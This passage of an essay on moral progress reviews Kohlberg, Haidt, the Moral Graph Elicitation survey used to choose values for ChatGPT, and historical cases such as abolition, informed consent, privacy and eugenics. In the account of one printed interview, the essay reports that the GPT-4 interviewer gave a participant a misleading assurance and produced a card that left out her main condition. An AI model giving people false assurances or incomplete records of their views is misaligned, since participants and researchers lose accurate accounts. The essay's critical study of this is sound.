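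We can't settle this by asking whether Babaji would prefer Stage 5 if he understood it, because he might understand it and still reject it. Crysdale argues more generally that some moral differences are real disagreements, not differences in development. She also criticises Kohlberg for attributing slower development among Atayal children to a "somewhat cognitively impoverished culture". We will seldom find evidence against a theory that explains disagreement by the other side's immaturity.

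### Reasons that come after the judgement

Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually reach moral judgements by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Many people say this is wrong, give reasons that the story has already ruled out, and stand by their judgement when they run out of reasons. Critics such as Edward Royzman have replied that many participants don't believe the siblings came to no harm, in which case their reasons are better than they seem.

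If Haidt is right, interviews about the Heinz dilemma may mostly measure how well people defend what they already think. Children's scores would then rise with age because children get better at arguing for their views.

Kohlberg's main evidence against such a view is that people's stages predict their conduct. In one study he cites, 42 percent of college students at lower stages cheated on a test, compared with 11 percent of those at Stages 5 and 6. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, where participants believed they were giving someone painful electric shocks, 75 percent of those at Stage 6 refused or quit, compared with 13 percent of everyone else. These large differences could have other causes, such as education. Kohlberg also later stopped treating Stage 6 as an established stage.

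Moral conduct doesn't always improve at higher stages, either. When students at Berkeley had to decide whether to join a sit-in over political speech, about 80 percent of those at Stage 6 took part, compared with half of those at Stage 5, 10 percent at Stages 3 and 4, and about 60 percent at Stage 2. Kohlberg thought that the Stage 2 students were acting from self-interest or revenge and that only the Stage 6 students understood the justice of the cause, but an observer could not have distinguished the two groups by their participation alone.

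Haidt thinks people seldom argue themselves out of an intuition, but that others can argue them out of it by making them see the case differently. The classroom studies fit this account about as well as they fit Kohlberg's. In an early study, Haidt and his colleagues found that people relied more on reasoning when judging Heinz than when judging harmless but offensive acts. Tom has probably done some reasoning too, since he has had a whole novel to read before answering. But he already likes his new value when he explains why he changed his mind.

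## Surveys that ask people which value is wiser

Tom likes his new value, which makes him a poor judge of whether it is an improvement. Researchers can instead survey people who have no stake in the answer. Klingefjord and colleagues tried a method called Moral Graph Elicitation on 500 Americans. Participants read about someone who had moved from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers then combined the answers into a moral graph, a network of values with arrows pointing from less wise values to wiser ones.

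The researchers wanted to find values that a chatbot could follow when users ask it divisive questions. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, supported the work. It is an early study, but it presents ideas from Taylor and Chang to far more people than most philosophers consult.

### From an interview to a values card

Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he spends all his time at his computer and refuses to do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

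A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Many people begin such interviews with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant had last lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it and what that person would notice. The questions were meant to identify what the researchers call attentional policies, the things a person pays attention to when choosing. The chatbot was also instructed to check that these mattered to the participant for their own sake.

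The interview produces a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of these policies. The card for "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the person towards their passions. Such a list is easier to apply than the word "curiosity" alone, and it helps show whether two people hold the same value. When a new card closely matched an existing one, the software showed the participant the existing card and asked how well it fitted. In a later check, 95 percent said the merged card represented them well.

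Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 percent of participants arrived at a card. They also print one interview in full, which shows how a card can leave out part of what a participant said. The participant first called abortion murder. When questioned, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant, and said she would have had an abortion. The chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own.

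The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone, but she still said no. When it asked again, this time only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she said yes, but only with fellow Christians. The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview, and the printed card doesn't mention Christians. The assurance was also misleading, because the survey was meant to find values to guide a chatbot that anyone might use.

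The interview brought out much more than her opening slogan, but it left out the condition she had insisted on most. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that conflicts between values are often illusory, because people with opposing slogans may care about similar things. This is plausible, but if cards tend to omit the part people would disagree about, they will make people seem to agree more than they do.

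### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" roughly as follows. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once they learn to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. Value A might clarify what was really important about B, or balance B with other important values. The first possibility comes from Taylor's work on removing errors and the second from Chang's comprehensive values.

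Suppose Clare asks her friend Tom for his opinion of her manuscript. Caring about her growth as a writer would be wiser than honesty here if Tom could choose all his replies by it. But if he considered only her growth, he might tell her falsely that an agent had loved her first chapter, if the lie would keep her writing. He probably still needs honesty, so caring about her growth adds to his values without replacing honesty. Respect for Clare is more plausibly wiser than honesty, because it already includes honesty and tact.

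An arrow therefore represents something narrower than extension. The new doctor who learned to value informed consent still needs kindness and concern for her patient's health, so by this definition there should be no arrow from kindness to informed consent, even though she has learned something important. A moral graph is likely to miss many extensions like hers.

### From a story to an arrow

The survey presents each pair of values through a short first-person story, rather than asking participants to apply this definition to two cards alone. GPT-4 first looks for pairs in which one value could plausibly be a wiser version of the other. For each pair, it writes notes on what both values were really about, what the person now understands about the first one, and how each item on the first card has changed. It then turns these notes into the story.

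In the printed example, the narrator used to believe in discipline and stuck to routines, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of reading that took no discipline. The narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow.

Each participant read three stories that resembled their own concerns, alongside the cards for the two values. They could answer that the narrator had become wiser, that the narrator hadn't, or that they weren't sure. According to the paper, an arrow needs a majority. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the researchers' first report on the trial in 2023, describes a fourth possible answer, that the two values are separate concerns. It also describes stricter rules, under which the researchers dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way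 or if the answers were too scattered.

### Ranking a small graph by hand

The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, to find the wisest values in a moral graph. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Similarly, a value ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values.

Suppose people judge Clare's growth wiser than both honesty and tact, and respect wiser than growth. In the usual version of PageRank, every value starts with a base score of 0.15 and passes on 85 percent of its total score, divided equally among its outgoing arrows.

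| Value | Arrows pointing to it | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Tact | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Clare's growth | 2 | 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) | 0.41 |
| Respect | 1 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.41 | 0.49 |

Counting arrows would put growth first, but PageRank puts respect first because the single arrow pointing to respect comes from a value that itself ranks highly. Different people's judgements can therefore build on one another, so someone who had thought only about honesty and growth would still help put respect first.

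The method assumes that if growth is wiser than honesty and respect is wiser than growth, then respect is wiser than honesty. The definition doesn't guarantee this. Tom might stop attending to honesty because caring about Clare's growth already makes him mention the dialogue. If he later replaced growth with another value, he might need honesty again, unless the new value also made him mention the dialogue. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say it needs more research.

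The winner can also depend on a single arrow. Without the arrow from growth to respect, respect would fall to 0.15 and growth would come first. PageRank produces a winner even when the judgements form a cycle. If people also judged honesty wiser than respect, growth would win with 1.33, ahead of respect with 1.28 and honesty with 1.24, although people would have judged each of the three less wise than some other value. So we should look for cycles before we trust a ranking.

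### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The graph had 85 distinct values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. The researchers ignored the arrows in that cycle when they ranked the values.

In the parenting case, participants judged igniting a child's curiosity wiser than instilling discipline. In the abortion case, they thought it wiser to help a confused person engage with their confusion than to help them follow their intuition. They did not rank curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, because neither value seemed to clarify or balance the other. This suggests that they weren't approving every change they read about.

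Participants seldom disagreed about which way an arrow should point. Of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes in the first report, the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. The later paper reports that conflicts left the graph without a recommendation about 4 percent of the time.

These figures are encouraging, but few people voted on each arrow. 500 people judging three stories each could give at most 1,500 judgements, an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows. Some of those judgements probably went to pairs that never got an arrow.

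A lack of cycles is also weaker evidence of order in a graph with so few arrows. If we joined 100 random pairs among 85 values and chose each arrow's direction at random, we would expect about one cycle of three or four values and several longer ones. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 picked related values, not random pairs. It still suggests that finding only one small cycle is modest evidence of order, and that a graph with ten times as many arrows would be a much better test.

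### Whether people felt the result was fair

The paper reports that 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by the process. About 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 percent said they had gained respect for the other participants.

The researchers also report a separate result of 89 percent, but they describe it in two ways. According to the main text, they showed participants their own value between two neighbouring values, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 percent thought its position was fair. In an appendix, they write that people whose value had lost endorsed the winning value over their own in 89 percent of cases.

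These are different questions, because someone can accept that a vote was fair and still think the voters were wrong. The second result would be much more interesting, because it would mean that people who held the earlier value agreed with the case for replacing it, as Taylor's transition arguments require. Even so, these people had not tried living by the winning value, so they could only guess that they would no longer need their own.

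For comparison, the researchers ran two surveys of 300 people each on pol.is, a website where participants vote on one another's short statements. Moral Graph Elicitation did better on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. But its participants also had a long interview with a chatbot that asked about their lives and kept thanking them for their answers. People might prefer that to voting on strangers' statements, regardless of what happened to their values afterwards. To find out what the moral graph adds, the researchers would have to give both groups the interview.

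The surveys asked only about the process, not about living with the results. In their first report, the researchers say satisfaction is likely to fall once moral graphs have real consequences that some people disagree with.

### Cards that fit every case

To test whether a value stated for one of the three questions would apply to the others, the researchers showed participants a mixture of cards and asked which would be wise to use in the case they had picked. Participants chose cards written for the same case 38.2 percent of the time and cards written for a different case 38.3 percent of the time.

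Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it might also mean that the cards were vague. If advice about a child's homework seems just as suitable for a girl considering an abortion, it may not have been very specific. Vague cards would count against another claim in the paper, that the cards give fine-grained guidance for particular contexts.

The equal percentages don't show that a typical card transfers well, because of how the researchers picked the cards. They started with popular and recent ones, then showed each participant the six closest to that participant's own value. A card from another case was therefore likely to appear only if it resembled something the participant already cared about. The result does show that people recognised related values across cases.

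We could learn more by asking people to use the cards to choose between particular replies. Even if everybody likes a card, it doesn't settle much if they use it to choose different replies.

### The rise of "Informed Autonomy"

In an ordinary vote, people with relevant experience can be outvoted by a large majority without it. Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that a moral graph would let such experience count without anyone first deciding who the experts were. To check this in the abortion case, they searched the interviews for people who said they had had an abortion or considered one, and found 60. These participants stated the value "Informed Autonomy" most often.

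As the researchers added arrows from more participants, Informed Autonomy rose to the top of the PageRank results. It slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. The two methods can differ for the same reason as in Tom's graph, where respect came first despite having fewer arrows than growth.

This result is attractive, but it concerns one value in one case. Only 22 percent of the 60 participants (about 13 people) stated the winning value, Informed Autonomy, and the group stated 20 different values in all. The woman who described her pregnancy scare in college seems to meet the researchers' test for relevant experience, but her card was "Religious Adherence". If experience of the decision makes someone an expert, most of the experts stated a value other than Informed Autonomy.

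This example alone can't support the abstract's claim that expert values "often" rise to the top. The researchers would need to show what happened to the other 19 values and repeat the comparison in cases where people can just as easily identify relevant experience, such as being the parent of a ten-year-old.

It's also unclear why the result should favour PageRank over voting. The two methods ranked the same value differently, and the higher ranking is a success only if we already think the value deserves it. Having faced the choice does seem relevant, since it can teach someone what the decision feels like and which advice is useless. But it doesn't make them right about everything, as two women who have had abortions can disagree completely about what a frightened girl most needs to hear.

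### Stories that make a change look good

The most serious problem with the design is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like an improvement. The researchers chose this because they wanted participants to judge whether a value clarified or balanced another, not just which one they liked. They concede that the method is open to bias from the model, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

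Consider how easily we can reverse the story about astronomy:

"I used to follow my curiosity. I read about astronomy for hours, then about bees, then about the Ottoman navy, and I never finished anything. Then a friend got me to spend half an hour every evening building a telescope. By spring I had seen Saturn's rings through it. I had always wanted to achieve something, and I did it through discipline."

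Many people would probably say that this narrator became wiser too. If they did, their approval of the original story would be weak evidence that curiosity is wiser than discipline. Taylor's requirement that no equally plausible story run the other way also applies here. The paper and its appendices don't describe any check using reversed stories, or sham stories in which someone moves to a plainly worse value.

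Persuasive stories could also explain why participants agreed so often and why the graph had so few cycles. If GPT-4 usually writes stories in which curiosity replaces discipline, and participants usually accept a well-told story, the graph will look orderly even if participants have no settled opinion. We can't tell from the published results how much of that order comes from GPT-4.

The stories also supply facts that favour one side. Anyone might agree that the disciplined narrator was wise to stop because he or she was exhausted, but that doesn't show that disciplined people generally have something to learn from curious ones. The story is also about the narrator's own hobby, yet its arrow helps determine what ChatGPT should tell the parent of a boy who won't do his homework. The boy may already be extremely curious about whatever is on his computer.

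In this survey, the narrator who presents the later value is happier for having adopted it. The sorting study of Kohlberg's stages more strictly excluded such differences from its statements.

### Judging a change without having made it

The definition of "wiser" depends on what happens after a person has learned to choose by the new value, but participants can answer without having lived by either value in the story. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it lets people learn from reasoning outside their own experience. People do this all the time, just as Tom can see what is wrong with flattery without becoming a flatterer.

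Some changes, however, are hard to judge without experience. A person who has never had children may find it obvious that parents should follow a child's curiosity, but may change their mind after raising a child. John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. The same seems true of many values, so it would be useful to compare the votes of people who have lived by both values with everyone else's. If the two groups agreed, inexperience would be less of a worry.

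All the participants also lived in one country. The researchers note that they don't know how well the process would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Participants there might disagree about more than the direction of the arrows. For example, a person who regards obedience to parents as part of a good life may not accept the printed story's premise that discipline and curiosity are two ways of pursuing the same personal achievement.

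Participants described what they care about, but most of the cards are instructions for ChatGPT. Someone might want a chatbot to encourage independent thought and still tell his own daughter exactly what to think. The researchers recognise that the best values for a person and for an AI system can differ. We may therefore learn little from a card about the working set of the person who wrote it.

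### What the agreement shows

Americans with different politics recognised values on a card, followed a story about a change, and mostly agreed on whether the change was a gain. If their values were irreconcilable, they might have split on most of the stories. This is evidence that moral disagreement is less complete than slogans make it sound.

In their first report, the researchers also looked for cases where a Republican and a Democrat chose different values but both judged a third wiser than either. They found many, and the third values would be good candidates for resolving a conflict. But each case required only one voter from each party, and with 500 participants some would probably turn up by chance. The share of each party that approved an arrow would be more informative.

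Agreement doesn't establish that the later value is better. Tocqueville's aristocrat could have found a large majority of her neighbours who agreed that a landowner grew wiser by becoming firmer with the villagers. A representative sample would at least have included the villagers, which is a good reason to use one, but even they might have approved of a story in which firmness brought peace and a good harvest.

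The survey also doesn't measure whether anyone's values changed. Participants read about an invented person, and they can agree that this person became wiser without using the new value in their own choices. To test whether the graph describes actual moral learning, researchers would have to follow people over time and see whether their values change in the direction of the arrows more often than in the opposite direction. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the generated stories with accounts of real changes from users' conversations, which would be a good start.

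### Later work and criticism

On the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader replied to *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, a post announcing the study, by asking whether the researchers had data on how changing the process affects the results. Someone in the discussion also questioned whether the format of the cards was responsible for the results. A language model trained on ordinary human writing already has a lot of moral common sense, and it can turn even a loosely worded value into a sensible reply. If so, a good answer from a chatbot using the graph would not show that the graph had found good values. One commenter also hoped that future projects would address moral conflict.

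In their first report, the researchers proposed a global survey with 100 cases instead of three, followed by a version of ChatGPT trained on the resulting graph. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal on the funding website Manifund, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The grant's short final report says that the money had come from other sources and refers readers to a newsletter, but doesn't mention the model, dataset or paper. Since then, the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter has mostly covered other subjects, such as the integrity of AI models and economic institutions after advanced AI.

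*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the survey part of a larger programme to get AI systems, and the companies, markets and governments around them, to serve what people value. It argues that a ranking of preferences can't do this because it leaves out people's reasons. If someone spends more time scrolling every month, the ranking records only that they prefer scrolling, not whether they have found something worthwhile or become addicted.

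They suggest four ways to limit what counts as a value or a norm:

- It could have to be of the right kind. Moral Graph Elicitation does this when it excludes criteria that matter only as a means.
- It could have to come from real practice, such as a community's acceptance of a norm or a person's struggle with a moral situation.
- It could have to pass a basic test of fitness, as honesty does by being useful to many people in many circumstances.
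- It could have to be a "stepwise, demonstrable improvement" over another value or norm.

Edelman and colleagues explain improvement using much the same ideas from Taylor and Chang that the survey uses. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman adds that people may want to learn a wiser value than their own, but not a wiser taste. For example, a manager who is bad at hiring may be glad to learn what a better manager looks for.

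Improvement can't be a requirement for every value, because the first value a person acquires has nothing to improve on. Tom may have learned to value honesty at four without giving up a worse value. Edelman and colleagues avoid this problem by offering improvement as one possible constraint among several.

It seems more useful as a condition on changes. Before an AI assistant treated a user's new habit as a new value, it could ask what the habit corrects or balances. Compulsive scrolling would probably fail this test, but Tom's flattery might pass, because the paper judges improvement from the perspective of the person who holds the value or of the moral community. If Tom is sincere, he can explain that honesty used to make him overlook his friends' feelings, and his grateful friends may agree.

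The paper adds no new trial to support the proposal. Edelman and colleagues call their approach "still mostly theoretical" and list as an open question whether moral graphs can work for larger and more diverse populations. Their evidence for moral graphs comes from the same 500 Americans. In their summary, 89 percent of those people thought both the process and the output were fair. In the earlier paper's main text, that figure was only the share who thought their own value had ended up in a fair place.

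## Historical cases in which a new value was adopted

Historians can study real societies that adopted a value and lived by it for decades, whereas participants in the moral graph survey judged invented people whose changes had no consequences. Most people now admire three of the four cases below: the British abolition of slavery, informed consent in medicine and the right to privacy. The fourth is eugenics, which reformers also presented as a new value that would settle social problems, and which did enormous harm.

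We can ask the same questions about each case: what people's earlier values left unresolved, what reformers introduced, who resisted and why, what happened when people lived by the new value, and whether that value extended an old one or applied it better.

### Judging a change by how it came about

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes to avoid the circularity objection by judging the process that produced a change in norms. If people arrived at a norm by learning or discovering something, we have a reason to think it is an improvement. She describes two ways of learning, reducing bias and trying out new arrangements in Mill's "experiments in living".

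Elizabeth Anderson is most concerned about the bias that comes from power. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), an interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she says that people who can impose rules on others tend to make rules that suit themselves, and then assume that everyone accepts them. Careful thought does little to prevent this bias. For example, the French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because society was violating their rights. He said that society was violating the rights of slaves too, but he proposed to free most of them over several decades.

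Anderson's remedy is "contention", which covers all the ways people complain about a rule and disrupt its normal operation, including petitions, boycotts and running away. She points out that American slaves kept escaping north, while free workers did not move south to become slaves. This counted against the claim by slavery's defenders that slaves were happier than northern wage workers. She compares contention to blinding in a drug trial, which makes a result more reliable but doesn't guarantee that it is true.

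Experiments in living matter because people often regret decisions they made carefully. According to Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, such experiments are more likely to correct bias when everyone affected can help design them and interpret the results. Her method therefore suggests three questions about any historical change:

1. Who had the power to set the old rule, and did it suit them?
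2. Could the people living under it object in ways that the powerful could not ignore?
3. What happened when people tried the new arrangement, and who got to judge the results?

### The abolition of slavery in the British Empire

In the early 1750s John Newton, the captain of a slave ship, thanked divine providence in his journal for revealing a planned revolt among his captives. Gresham College's *Slavery* quotes the entry, in which he describes putting some boys in irons and "slightly in the thumb screws" to make them confess. Newton later became a priest and wrote "Amazing Grace". Anderson opens her 2014 lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* with his life, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. Newton was deeply religious while he worked in the slave trade but had no scruples about it. He looked back on it with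 horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

As a captain, Newton had values that gave him a clear but terrible answer about what to do, so he was not stuck the way Tom was with Clare's novel. Other people had more doubts. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes an older consensus that slavery was a fact of life and a tolerable evil. Someone who calls slavery a tolerable evil already has a value that counts against it, but gives that value too little weight to change anything.

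The historian Christopher Brown argues in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the American Revolution created the conditions for an abolition movement. In the 1770s Americans and Britons blamed each other for slavery, which made it harder for either to keep treating it as nobody's fault. Campaigners formed a committee in 1787 and made abolition a mass cause within a few years. Cambridge Papers' *The Abolition of the Slave Trade* lists petitions, posters, rallies and book tours among their methods, and reports that up to 400,000 Britons stopped buying sugar and rum from slave plantations.

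Planters and merchants resisted abolition of the slave trade because they stood to lose a fortune. According to The New York Review of Books, the historian Seymour Drescher has evidence that British slavery was expanding when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. If he is right, the campaigners overcame a strong economic interest, and it is less likely that their moral case merely justified ending a trade that no longer paid.

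Some of the hesitation came from abolitionists. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote in 1807 that slaves were not yet capable of enjoying freedom. The Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* quotes his prediction that immediate freedom would ensure "not only their masters' ruin, but their own". Like Condorcet, he recognised that slavery was wrong but thought slaves should remain enslaved for a while longer.

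Anderson's emphasis on resistance from below fits the emancipation of enslaved people better than it fits the 1807 ban on the slave trade. Animal Charity Evaluators reports a consensus among historians that the threat of slave uprisings did not play a major role in the ban, and that opponents of abolition mentioned the threat far more often than supporters did. Before emancipation, however, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica began a strike for wages at Christmas 1831 that grew into a revolt. The revolt made it hard for planters to keep claiming that their workers were content, and Parliament passed an emancipation act less than two years later.

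The act took effect in 1834 and applied to about 800,000 people. Parliament paid their owners £20 million and the slaves nothing. It also made most of them keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", without wages for much of the week, until protests in Britain and the colonies ended the arrangement in 1838. But Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone at once. The freed people did not rise up or starve, and the estates went on making sugar, so Wilberforce's prediction was wrong where it was tested most directly.

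Elsewhere the results were harder to interpret. In 1853 the Westminster Review called emancipation England's "great philanthropic experiment", and many people judged it by the sugar harvest. Encounter Books' *On the British Slave Trade, Abolitionism, and Amnesia* says that many former slaves left to farm their own land, and that free labour proved more expensive and less reliable than slave labour. A planter would call this a failure, but a woman who had left his estate to grow her own food might see it as the purpose of emancipation. Antigua kept its workers partly because it had little spare land for them to move to, so its good harvests did not show how free they were.

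Anderson's third question is essential because different people draw different conclusions from the same harvest figures. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States helped determine what freedom would mean. They contested the terms of their work and ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them based on moral argument alone.

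Most of the change in British views of slavery looks like a better application of an old value. Britons had long boasted of their liberty, and abolitionists applied that value to enslaved people too. Nickel (2025) notes in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher called this "redeployment". It is more plausible that people gained a new value after emancipation. An abolitionist who had opposed slavery only because it was cruel, and who then learned from freed people to care whether workers controlled their own time, would have gained a new value.

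That value had limits. Planters replaced many of the workers they had lost with Indian labourers on long contracts. *Emancipation to Indenture* reports that a growing number of scholars call the conditions of this labour "a new system of slavery". Before 1840 the Colonial Office had rejected public schemes of this kind as inhumane.

### Informed consent

In 1767 an English court ruled against two practitioners who had rebroken a man's healing leg without his consent. The judges thought a patient should know what is about to happen so that he can take courage. They valued consent because it helped the patient get through the operation. Consent became a value in its own right only when people cared about a patient's say over his own body even when it did not improve his health.

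Doctors were slow to accept that patients should make informed decisions about their own treatment. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, in 1847, required patients to obey their doctors promptly and without question. Judges began to use the phrase "informed consent" in 1957, in the case of Martin Salgo, whose legs were paralysed after a test on his aorta. Nobody had explained the risks to him. In 1972 a federal court in Washington ruled in *Canterbury v. Spence* that doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, instead of what doctors customarily mentioned.

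Older medical values left a choice in breast cancer treatment unresolved. For much of the twentieth century, American surgeons often did the biopsy and removed the breast under a single anaesthetic, so a woman went to sleep not knowing whether she would wake with both breasts. In 1985 a large trial led by the surgeon Bernard Fisher found that women who had only the tumour removed survived as long as those who lost the breast. A doctor who cared only about survival then had no basis for choosing between the operations. Women had strong reasons for preferring one or the other, such as their feelings about losing a breast or having weeks of radiation, but surgeons had to ask to learn what those reasons were.

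The doctors who resisted telling patients they had cancer mostly thought they were being kind. When Donald Oken surveyed 219 doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90 percent preferred not to tell. They expected the truth to destroy patients' hope. Most said they had learned this from experience, but few had ever followed a different policy, so they had little evidence of how patients would react to being told.

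When other researchers repeated the survey at another hospital in 1979, 97 percent of the doctors preferred to tell patients they had cancer. Such a complete reversal in eighteen years suggests that the feared disasters were rare, but it doesn't show that the doctors had all come to value their patients' choices. By then more cancers could be treated, so the truth was more useful to patients, and doctors had more reason to fear lawsuits.

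In practice, informed consent also fell short of what the court opinions called for. In 1980 Barrie Cassileth and colleagues questioned 200 cancer patients within a day of their signing consent forms. Only 60 percent understood the purpose and nature of their treatment, and only 55 percent could name one major risk. A hospital can follow the norm by collecting signatures even if no one who works there holds the value behind it.

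Not everyone wanted the change. Leslie Blackhall and colleagues (1995) asked 800 elderly people in Los Angeles whether doctors should tell a patient about a cancer that has spread. About 87 percent of European Americans and 88 percent of African Americans said yes, compared with 65 percent of Mexican Americans and 47 percent of Korean Americans. Some of those who said no thought the family should hear the news and make the decisions. A doctor who insists on telling such a patient everything may override her wishes while trying to respect them. A sensible compromise is to ask each patient first how much she wants to know.

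By Anderson's standards the process was fairly good. Doctors had set the old rule, and patients, journalists and judges outside the profession forced them to defend it. Whether the result was an extension depends on whose working set we consider. Courts could say they were applying an old right to control one's own body. For many doctors, though, the value was new, as we can tell from cases where consent and health conflict. A surgeon who values consent only because it helps patients recover has no reason to accept a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion. A surgeon who would accept it even without legal pressure has come to care about something new.

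### Privacy and the press camera

Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two Boston lawyers, published *The Right to Privacy* in 1890, two years after Kodak began selling a cheap, portable camera. Until then most people had to sit still for a photographer, and if he sold the portrait without permission, a court could find that he had broken an implied agreement. A stranger with a hand-held camera had no agreement with the people he photographed. Libel law didn't help them either, because the picture was accurate.

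Warren and Brandeis argued that judges had been protecting privacy for years under other names. In their example, a man mentions in a letter to his son that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. Courts would stop a stranger from publishing the letter, to protect what they called a property right. But hardly anyone would pay for such a sentence, and the man cares about keeping the fact private, not about owning the sentence. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the law already recognised a right "to be let alone", and that courts could apply it to photographs and gossip columns. They made an exception for matters of public interest.

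If they were right, privacy resembles the case of Chang's two secretaries, because judges were already applying the value without naming it. But lawyers have a professional reason to present a new value as an old one, since judges are supposed to apply the law and leave new rights to the legislature.

Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina, in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022), explain cases like this with Dewey's theory of inquiry. They treat values as tools that people bring from earlier experience to judge new situations. A technology can create a situation where these tools work poorly. People's first reactions of approval or unease can then lead, through inquiry, to a judgement about that situation. If the judgement proves useful in other situations, it can become a general value that people share. Nickel describes this as the difference between valuing, which is a reaction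 to something, and values, which people can name and argue about.

Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three possible outcomes. Roughly, people may find that an existing value covers the new situation after all, they may change what an existing value means, or a new one may emerge. Only the last is clearly an extension. Their example is the right to be forgotten, which grew out of people's dislike of the Internet's unlimited memory. In 2014 the European Court of Justice upheld the complaint of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose name still brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about a forced sale of his property to pay his debts. Nothing in the notices was false or secret. He objected that people could find them so easily after so long, which had not been much of a problem when old newspapers sat in library basements. (His victory made the debts famous.)

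Nickel calls a change emergent when many people adopt values for a new activity without giving up values they held before. He imagines Jones, a teenager in California in the 1990s, who makes friends online and comes to value playfulness and open access there. Jones's parents don't understand computers, and he is too young to have had settled values about using them. Jones keeps his other values when he logs off. Nickel contrasts this with a simple model of change in which nearly everyone in a society replaces one set of values with another.

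An emergent value can arise without a crisis. Tom extended his values because he didn't know what to say to Clare, but Jones acquired new ones without being stuck. Nickel expects the conflicts to come later, when people from a small, insulated group encounter everyone else's values. For example, someone who grew up sharing everything freely may get a job at a record company.

He lists informational privacy among the values that emerged with the early Internet. This is doubtful, since Warren and Brandeis were already complaining about the spread of accurate information in their 1890 article. It seems more likely that the meaning of an existing value changed in the 1990s. Privacy is a better candidate for an emergent value in 1890, although even then it drew on older ideas about the home.

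Newspapers and advertisers had an obvious reason to resist the new right to privacy. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected the claim of Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on 25,000 posters without asking her. The majority feared a flood of lawsuits and a threat to the press. The ruling outraged the public, and the legislature passed a law against such advertising the next year. Alton Parker, the chief judge who wrote the opinion, ran for president in 1904 and complained that photographers wouldn't leave him alone. Roberson replied in an open letter that, by his own ruling, he had no right to object. Parker is a strong example for Anderson of a powerful man who saw no problem with a rule until he had to live under it.

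Privacy also favors some people over others, however. Warren and Brandeis were writing in 1890 for people prominent enough to appear in the gossip columns. That same year Jacob Riis published *How the Other Half Lives*, with photographs of New York's slums. He took some of them by entering crowded lodgings at night and setting off flash powder in front of people who had been asleep. Those people had stronger grounds for complaint than most of Boston society, but his pictures also helped to bring about better housing. And long before 1890, judges had cited the privacy of the home as a reason not to punish men who beat their wives.

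### Eugenics

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that vaccines and asylums allow the weaker members of a society to have children, which he thought harmful to the race. But he added that people could not suppress their sympathy for the weak without damaging the noblest part of their nature. He thought sympathy conflicted with the welfare of future generations, and he chose sympathy.

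Charles Darwin's cousin Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, thought that people could protect the inborn quality of future generations and still be kind to everyone already alive, if they considered that quality when deciding who should have children. He hoped that this concern would spread like a new religion. It became almost that for many educated people, and reformers offered it as an answer to crime, poverty and the cost of asylums.

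Judged only by its structure, this was a neat extension. It kept the older values, explained why they had seemed to conflict, and gave officials a course of action. Its supporters could also have written a persuasive transition story about moving from charity that relieved suffering for a day to a wiser charity that prevented it.

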